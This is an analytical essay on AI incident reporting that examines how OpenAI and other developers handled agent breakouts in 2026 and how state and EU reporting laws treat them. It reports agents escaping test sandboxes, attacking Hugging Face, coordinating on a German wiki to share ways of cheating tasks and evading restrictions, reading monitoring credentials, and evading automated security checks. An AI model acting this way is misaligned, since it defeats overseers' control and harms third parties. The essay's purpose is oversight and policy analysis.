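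The on-call staff probably had reasons for their advice. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to test how well models could hack. Scanning a network is roughly what one would expect from a model in such a test, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Stopping a test also loses time and annoys colleagues immediately, whereas the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. Employees who keep quiet about doubtful incidents face the same trade-off.

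The objection is right that reporting alone would not have stopped the test. But the on-call staff's role was to pass information up as well as to make decisions, and the matter seems to have gone no higher after they gave their advice. If a rule had required them to send the finding up whatever they advised, someone more senior could have overruled them, and the leaders handling the July outage would have had the finding. The objection also has little bearing on the May warning, since there is no sign that the warning reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests.

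Senior people might not have stopped the tests. According to a New York Times report carried by DT Next, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

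The newspaper saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than recollection alone, but the employees spoke anonymously and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Large companies also receive many warnings, and the public mostly hears about the ones that come true. Still, this warning was specific and was right about the weakness that mattered, since the monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught the agents was not running on those tests.

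These employees had warned executives directly, so no intermediary could soften the message. Their warning was also about a weakness rather than an event, and it would be hard to write a factual trigger for "not enough monitoring". A duty on the recipients might have helped more. For example, OpenAI's executives could have been required to give a written answer to any warning about the safety of tests and copy it to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Executives may be more careful about putting a release date ahead of monitoring if the board will read their reply.

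OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, was already in place and says the company expects staff to report conduct that might break its policies. It also has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing, according to an analysis by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

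Unlike most of the reporting systems described earlier, the policy sets a deadline for the person who receives the report, and its check for retaliation is a sensible protection. But it suits problems that develop slowly. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July and the attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, well before a 30-day update would have been due.

### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters revealed a second case in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They reported that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board. Two outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits there, in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backup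 copies.

The researchers found the edits in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, emphasised that no monitoring system had brought the case to light. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation.

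OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false, but did not say when officials learned of the wiki. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI did not give this date in its later public statement either. The allegation that officials withheld the news therefore rests on anonymous sources, but OpenAI could easily have rebutted it by giving a date and has not done so.

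Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed the company's full statement, which explained why it had not disclosed the wiki incident. OpenAI had classed the wiki as misalignment, similar to examples it had already published, and had no standard for disclosing misalignment. It had classed the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, so it followed an established procedure and told the public the day after making the connection.

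The two cases differed in that the agents took private data from Hugging Face but mainly posted messages on the wiki. OpenAI had a procedure for disclosing security incidents, but employees decided what counted as one by judging how much the event mattered, and their decision determined whether anyone outside the company would hear about it. A factual trigger, such as "an agent has written to a website that belongs to somebody else without permission", would have covered both cases without requiring that judgement. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the wiki, but whether European law required one is a separate question.

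Two days before the Reuters story, Casar had complained that OpenAI was not answering questions from Congress. The questions included how often in the past year a model used inside the company had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. The answers would give a capture rate, meaning the share of these events that were disclosed. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that rate, and the wiki gives some reason not to assume it is high.

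### How other developers found theirs

Other developers, like OpenAI, discovered such incidents late. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its tests after the Hugging Face breach. It found three cases in which Claude had reached the internet from wrongly configured hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The New York Times reported that Google and Meta had also disclosed escapes from testing, in which their models attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened.

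Anthropic's review worked like the chart reviews that inspectors used in hospitals. OpenAI also searched its own records and found further cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time. AI developers have an advantage over hospitals in such reviews, because their logs record almost everything a model does and other models can help to read them. A developer could search a random sample of its logs every month instead of waiting for a rival to have an accident.

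OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, and the New York Times cites experts who consider its cases the most troubling. Part of the difference may come from how hard each company looked and how much it chose to publish, so the public evidence does not show that OpenAI's models or reporting are worse than its competitors'. Edmondson faced the same difficulty with the nursing units that had the most recorded errors. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may never have looked for them.

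Telling those affected can take even longer than telling the public. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, the government agency that pays benefits, that OpenAI's agents had got into one of the agency's websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion for some of that time. Altman said the company had been slower than it wanted to be because it was working through petabytes of logs and dealing with the organisations affected.

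### Tens of thousands of cases

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Anews' summary of the story, *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), the figure includes failed attempts to get around safeguards and some tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone.

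Even rare misbehaviour matters for the design of a reporting duty, because developers can run their models hundreds of thousands of times. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could not finish the task without escaping. A company that made 400,000 runs a year and saw attempts at that rate would have 6,000 attempts a year, or about 16 a day. A rule that required staff to wake the head of security for each one would soon be abandoned.

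If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, there would be 60 successes a year, or roughly one a week, and a senior person could hear about every one. The urgent duty should therefore cover models that get out. Attempts still matter, as the close encounters near Reagan National Airport did, but software can count them and alert someone when the rate rises. OpenAI's investigators later found such a trend in agents' serious unauthorised communication, which had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the attack. That increase might well have justified stopping the run, even though no single message would have justified a phone call at night.

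Alarm fatigue may also help to explain the on-call staff's decision in June, but OpenAI has not said how many alerts they were receiving.

### A rule to pause

In August, OpenAI announced new rules for responding to incidents. Software that reads the models' reasoning now alerts security and research staff, and OpenAI aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting the behaviour that triggered it. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

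This change best addresses the failure of 27 June. Staff then seem to have asked whether the activity was dangerous enough to justify stopping the test. Under the new rule, they would have to ask whether the alert was false, and they already knew it was not. The rule now favours a pause when staff are in doubt. As with a standing duty to report, they need a reason not to act.

The first alert also comes from a machine, so it doesn't depend on an employee being willing to risk looking foolish or annoying a manager. But the 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone has to decide which those are. The June alert came from a different tool, which had detected network scanning, and it might not have ranked as severe. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models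 involved in the breach. The monitoring could still miss an agent whose written reasoning doesn't reveal what it is doing.

OpenAI is also writing a list of *severity-based escalation triggers*, which will state which behaviours staff must escalate and how the company must respond at each level. The examples so far include attempts to cross a test's boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs, and getting around another organisation's security. The coordination trigger would have covered the message board in both May and June. The trigger for attempts to cross a test's boundaries could produce thousands of reports unless OpenAI groups them or has software count them. The company also promised to settle who can stop a run and who must approve a restart, which nobody seems to have made clear before 7 July.

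An incident on 20 September tested the new alerts. A research model in training got around network restrictions and contacted a chatbot outside the company. According to Tom's Hardware, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied, the run continued after the alert for about five times as long as it should have.

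Detection and reporting worked far better than in July, when the agents went unnoticed for eleven days, but the response to the alert failed. Staff who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked, although OpenAI has not given this explanation. Whatever the cause, a rule to pause should require a named person to confirm that the run has stopped.

OpenAI responded by suspending training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models. Days later, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model at the time, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. If the employees' account of the earlier emails is accurate, executives had previously put the release schedule first, so this decision was a marked change. But the decision followed a public scandal, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat an unwelcome warning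 without one.

### Who decides what the public hears

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, set up a separate process for telling the public. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate it and whether to disclose it. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

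Taken together, OpenAI's old and new rules combine duties with a good deal of discretion.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Duty or discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report possible breaches of company policy | All staff | A duty, though staff must judge what might be a breach |
| Escalate listed behaviours | Staff and monitoring software | A duty once OpenAI finishes the list |
| Pause unless a severe alert proves false within 30 minutes | Staff who receive the page | A duty, for the most severe alerts only |
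| Flag a case for possible disclosure | Any employee | Discretion |
| Investigate and publish a flagged case | Senior safety and alignment staff | Discretion |
| Publish within 6 or 12 business days | OpenAI | A voluntary target, with none for larger investigations |

OpenAI has thus moved towards fixed rules for stopping its models but kept its discretion over what it tells the public. This makes some sense, because a pause is urgent and easy to reverse, whereas a hasty announcement could expose a weakness that another company has not yet fixed. OpenAI also says it will lean towards disclosure when it is unsure how much an incident matters, which is a better default than the one it applied to the wiki.

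A case now depends on three decisions before anyone outside the company hears of it. An employee has to decide to flag it, and senior staff have to decide first to investigate and then to publish. If each decision went in favour of disclosure 80% of the time, only about half of all cases would come out. Employees who think the reviewers are wrong can appeal to senior leadership, which is useful, but senior leaders share the company's interest in avoiding embarrassment. Sending every decision not to investigate or publish to the board's safety committee would take little effort and would not depend on an employee being willing to appeal.

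The six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework show how much faster it will have to disclose them to meet its two targets. It made the most recent discovery on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so even that incident took 38 days to become public, more than twice the longer target. In another case, a model uploaded a file to the public internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026 and disclosed it nearly four months later. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to report several cases together.

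The deadlines may also not cover the cases that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI expects to use the slow track, which has no deadline, mainly for complex incidents that involve other organisations. Both the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki incident would probably go on that track. The company can publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI could follow the Army's example and commit to announcing within six business days that an incident has affected somebody else, and explain what happened later.

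When flagging is optional for everybody, each witness can also leave it to a colleague. Developers could solve this simply by making the person in charge of each test responsible for flagging any listed behaviour, while leaving everyone else free to flag it too. Under that rule, OpenAI would at least have known whom to ask about what the internal team saw in May.

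## What frontier AI developers are now required to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. OpenAI decided for itself when to tell the public about the German wiki, and legislators wanted to give developers less discretion over such decisions. But the American laws cover only very severe events, and few of the incidents that became known in 2026 clearly qualify.

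### One definition in three states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report a *critical safety incident*, and all three define it in the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, which has four categories:

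- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

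A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in certain ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the developer has released it.

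Under this definition, a developer would not have to report even the theft of the world's most capable model's weights to any of the three states, unless the theft led to injuries or enormous damage.

Reporting deadlines differ by state. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of Senate Bill 315, also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

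The developer can file a short first report and amend it later. The report must include the date, a plain description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, so someone has to check the incident against the definition before reporting. An Army director, by contrast, can phone about an incident that only "may require" a report.

The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI* reported a maximum of $3 million per violation in Illinois. In California and New York, these penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report but face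 no such fine if they don't. For a developer above that threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the bad publicity from an incident could easily cost more.

| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
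| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $3 million per violation | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

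### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 55* page.

A code of practice turns "undue delay" into days. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, while Meta declined and has to show compliance in some other way. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, list the deadlines:

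| Kind of incident | Time to report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

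This reporting threshold is far lower than the American one. A single death is enough to require a report, and developers must report stolen model weights within five days even if nobody is hurt. The final report must also explain the incident, whereas the American states require little more than a summary.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI voluntarily announced its role in the breach a day after making the connection, well within all of these deadlines. It is unclear whether the company had to tell any government. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state definition to the breach that July and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

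The first three categories require actual harm, and the breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage. The models had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The definition of catastrophic risk describes such conduct, but the breach was far too small to meet it.

The fourth category does not require harm, but it sets several conditions that a lawyer could dispute. Arnold and Llerena thought the models may have deceived OpenAI, because the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. On another reading, the models used every available means to finish the task, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The condition about evaluations is easier to satisfy, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and had not designed the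 test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties.

Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding humans. That sounds a lot like subverting controls, but it does not settle whether the breach demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

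Requiring all the conditions at once makes a report unlikely even when each condition is plausible. Suppose a company's lawyer sees a 70% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that it would accept that the test was not designed to elicit the deception, and a 50% chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28%, so the lawyer can honestly advise that the company probably doesn't have to report.

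Arnold and Llerena also object that the company may need to investigate before it knows whether a model deceived it, although one purpose of a report is to make such information available. The law in effect requires the company to have its findings before it can give the first notice.

In Europe, the reporting duties may not cover unreleased models. The Next Web argues that the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the main driver of the attack was a research model it had never released. The Act's wording gives this argument some support. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

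But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Arnold and Llerena distinguish it from the unreleased model. If Sol was already on the European market, the duty could apply to its part in the attack. Article 55 also tells companies to assess risks that stem from the development of these models, which would be odd if everything before release were exempt. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that this covers only the development of models that later go on sale. The European Commission received a report about the German wiki, but that doesn't resolve the matter, since companies can also report incidents voluntarily.

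Fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web. These demands came after the breach was public, so they cannot replace a duty to report incidents that nobody outside the company knows about.

### How the American definition became so narrow

Legislators considered wider definitions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments to SB 53 had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". An early New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the escape of a model's weights, and the critical failure of technical controls. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but no harm had to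 occur.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have met that definition. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, but it would have had fewer conditions to argue about.

According to City & State New York (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. New York's legislature instead secured a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test. This is an improvement for incidents on the list, but incidents not on it have no deadline.

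### When a company "discovers" an incident

A company learns of an incident through its staff, its software or an outsider, but SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's discovery. The American nuclear regulator generally measures the reporting deadline from the day a technician sees the problem.

If California did require a report whenever a model under test reached the internet without permission, the 15-day deadline would depend on whose knowledge counted as the company's. An OpenAI team saw a model do this in late May. If the team's knowledge counted, the 15 days would have run out by mid-June, before the alert of 27 June. If only executives' or lawyers' knowledge counted, the 15 days might not have started until July. On the second reading, the company stays within the law if an employee tells nobody or a manager avoids asking.

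New York and Illinois partly deal with this, because a developer that has the facts cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. But someone still has to bring those facts to whoever represents the company. None of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the reporting section of the Illinois law requires individual employees to tell a manager anything. European aviation law does require individuals to report.

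The laws affect reporting inside the company indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can penalise it for not following the framework. A company that writes a strict reporting duty for staff into its framework therefore risks a fine if it doesn't enforce that duty. Unfortunately, this gives companies an incentive to describe their process vaguely, because that carries less risk.

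The European code requires more. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must maintain channels for reporting concerns, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and keep the people who manage risk independent. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, signatories must also monitor outside sources such as media reports and research papers for serious incidents. This is at least a limited duty to look for incidents, but none of these measures requires employees to report what they have seen.

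### What SB 53 adds for whistleblowers

SB 53 relies on protecting staff from retaliation to get information from them. Developers may not retaliate against *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law on frontier AI.

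If an employee shows that their disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This protection is strong, but many of the people likely to see an incident first may not have it. An engineer who maintains test servers, for example, may not count as responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A general law protects other Californian employees who report legal violations, but a model that reaches the internet without hurting anyone may not involve one. Protection is therefore weakest for people who report early and ambiguous signs of trouble.

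The whistleblower chapter also defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the reporting chapter, including theft of model weights that damages only property. Someone whose job is to prevent such a theft can be a covered employee, even though the company may not have to report the theft.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their disclosures. At least once a quarter, they must also share disclosures and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused. This is one of the few rules in SB 53 that stop a middle manager from withholding a report from senior leadership. But like OpenAI's 30-day updates, quarterly sharing is too slow for an incident that lasts only days.

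Whistleblower protections differ elsewhere. New York's final law has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois has both protections and confidential channels. In Europe, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Employees with contracts under EU law were also due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026.

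### What the companies ask of their staff

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is stricter about reporting people than about reporting models. OpenAI lists bypassing access controls among the misconduct it expects staff to report, and tells anyone who is unsure whether something qualifies to "tell us anyway". But a model bypassing access controls is an AI safety concern. The policy calls raising such concerns "appropriate and encouraged", and asks staff to escalate them if discussion has not resolved the problem and it needs more attention.

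For ordinary staff at OpenAI, reporting a model's behaviour is closer to a request than a duty. An engineer who mentions an escaped agent to a colleague and gets a reassuring answer could reasonably stop there. Managers have a firmer obligation because OpenAI expects them to escalate issues promptly, although the policy sets no deadline.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its published framework under SB 53, does not say that staff must escalate what they see. It lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect an incident, alongside automated monitoring and users' complaints, and commits OpenAI to analysing whether the law requires a report. A separate internal plan covers how to rate an incident's severity and which teams to notify. The list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which OpenAI began writing after the breach, would go further than either document.

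In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at the other large American developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), though any of them may have had unpublished rules. OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger safeguards than its standard level, and Google said it aimed to share information about models that posed a serious unmitigated risk. Those two commitments concern a model's capabilities and don't specify what an employee should do after an incident.

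Since January 2026, SB 53 has required every large developer it covers to let some employees report anonymously. The public evidence therefore shows at most that staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI *may* report, not whether they must. The most specific public answer about preparation came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, which told the institute that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and 24-hour contacts with government agencies.

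### What happens to the reports

California has an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could have reported the breach itself if it thought the definition applied. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. This is questionable because outsiders discovered both the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki before OpenAI told anyone about them.

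Nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell whether any developer has filed a report, because the law exempts reports from public-records requests. California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists no summaries so far. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. If California's summary shows no incidents for 2026, that could mean either that none occurred or that none were reported, as with a low error count in a hospital unit.

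Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar rules. A state could learn about dangerous internal models from these summaries before an incident, but each developer decides how to carry out the assessment.

Federal rules may eventually replace some state reporting. According to the text on Counsel Stack, California can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. New York has a similar clause but requires copies of the reports, and Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. If a proposal now pending in Congress, such as Representative Moran's draft or the FRONTIER Act, led to a weaker rule, developers would still have to report to the states unless Congress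 also overrode state law.

### How wide the duty should be

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for narrow mandatory reporting. The forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it speaks for companies that would have to report. The forum wants governments to define reportable incidents precisely and leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

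The forum makes a serious argument against broad or vague triggers. They would produce so many reports that the important ones would be hard to find, as in the model of over-reporting by banks. Companies would also interpret a vague rule differently, so nobody could compare their reports. And if telling a competitor about a near miss could create a legal duty to report it, company lawyers would advise against telling the competitor. The forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this has already led to concrete safety improvements, though it gives no examples.

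Arnold and Llerena want a much lower threshold for reporting. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose failures of safety and security. They also want governments to have more information about unreleased models, because developers use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. To limit the burden on companies, they would allow slower reports for most events, a brief notice when a company is still containing the problem, and anonymous or combined reports.

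Both sides accept that a company should not have to complete an investigation before the first deadline, and both want clear confidentiality rules. They disagree mainly about whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. Compulsion did not discourage Denmark's pilots from reporting, but they also gained protection from punishment, which SB 53 does not offer developers.

There is also some reason to doubt that voluntary sharing is enough. Anthropic had been party to the forum's agreement for more than a year when, after the Hugging Face breach, it checked its own tests for escapes. This suggests that news of one definite incident can prompt other companies to look for incidents of their own. It doesn't prove that sharing under the agreement failed, because nobody outside the forum knows what members had told one another before Anthropic's check.

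Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on which information is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks. That is a sensible aim for legislators, but it works poorly as a reporting trigger because employees would have to guess what a government would find surprising. Their suggestion that a regulator should refine the list is more practical. New York's law lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office may be able to add narrower, factual triggers without a new statute. California's law provides for yearly advice on updating the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of a critical safety incident.

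Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a way to write such triggers. The World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Their equivalent for AI covers stolen weights, loss of the developer's control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, all regardless of harm. They tested a framework containing this criterion and seven others on ten incidents. It marked five for international escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three.

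One of the discarded cases was a failure to escalate a credible warning. Discarding it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the framework was meant to decide which incidents need an international response. But it shows that even criteria designed to catch more incidents can exclude a breakdown in internal reporting.

Hybrid proposals use more than one reporting system. In 2024, Dixon and Frase, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) proposes a "federated" system in which government, industry and non-profits use the same reporting standard. This would help when different people see different parts of an incident, but it would not by itself settle which events must be reported, which is what the forum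 and its critics disagree about.

### How far aviation and medicine are a guide

Wei and Heim compared nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. Mandatory reporting usually covered severe harm, while near-miss reporting tended to be voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum wants roughly this arrangement for AI. But Wei and Heim doubt that AI can simply copy aviation's voluntary scheme, and the differences between the industries also affect mandatory reporting.

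Many aviation events, such as collisions, are easy to define. In AI, "deception" and "loss of control" are much harder to define, and companies can exploit unclear wording. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breach laws, which in some states exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Some AI events are easy to define, such as a model using a password that nobody had given it or writing to another company's server.

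The small number of frontier developers makes anonymity difficult. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report because thousands of other pilots could have written it, but a description of a large AI incident might immediately identify the company. Competition may also discourage developers from taking part. When American railways tried a scheme modelled on NASA's, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. But a government could afford to station inspectors at a handful of AI companies, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants.

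AI developers also have many events that might count. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Neither a state office nor a developer's head of security could read a report on every attempt by a model to do something forbidden. European financial regulation partly solves this problem by requiring companies to group computer failures that share a root cause and assess them together. Gomez and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, along with watching for abnormal changes in the rate of a continuing problem. A developer could send the state a quarterly count of attempted escapes and an immediate report of any that succeeded.

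Machine logs are the biggest advantage AI has over medicine in incident reporting, because software could report some events to a regulator automatically, as nuclear plants' data links do in an emergency. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Publishing these records could reveal security weaknesses, so giving a regulator confidential access seems a better first step.

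Logs are useful only if the agents cannot tamper with them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets during the breach, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Records that trigger reports should therefore be kept on a system that the models under test cannot reach.

Someone also has to compare the logs with the reports. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its procedure for identifying incidents without checking whether it reported the incidents in its logs.
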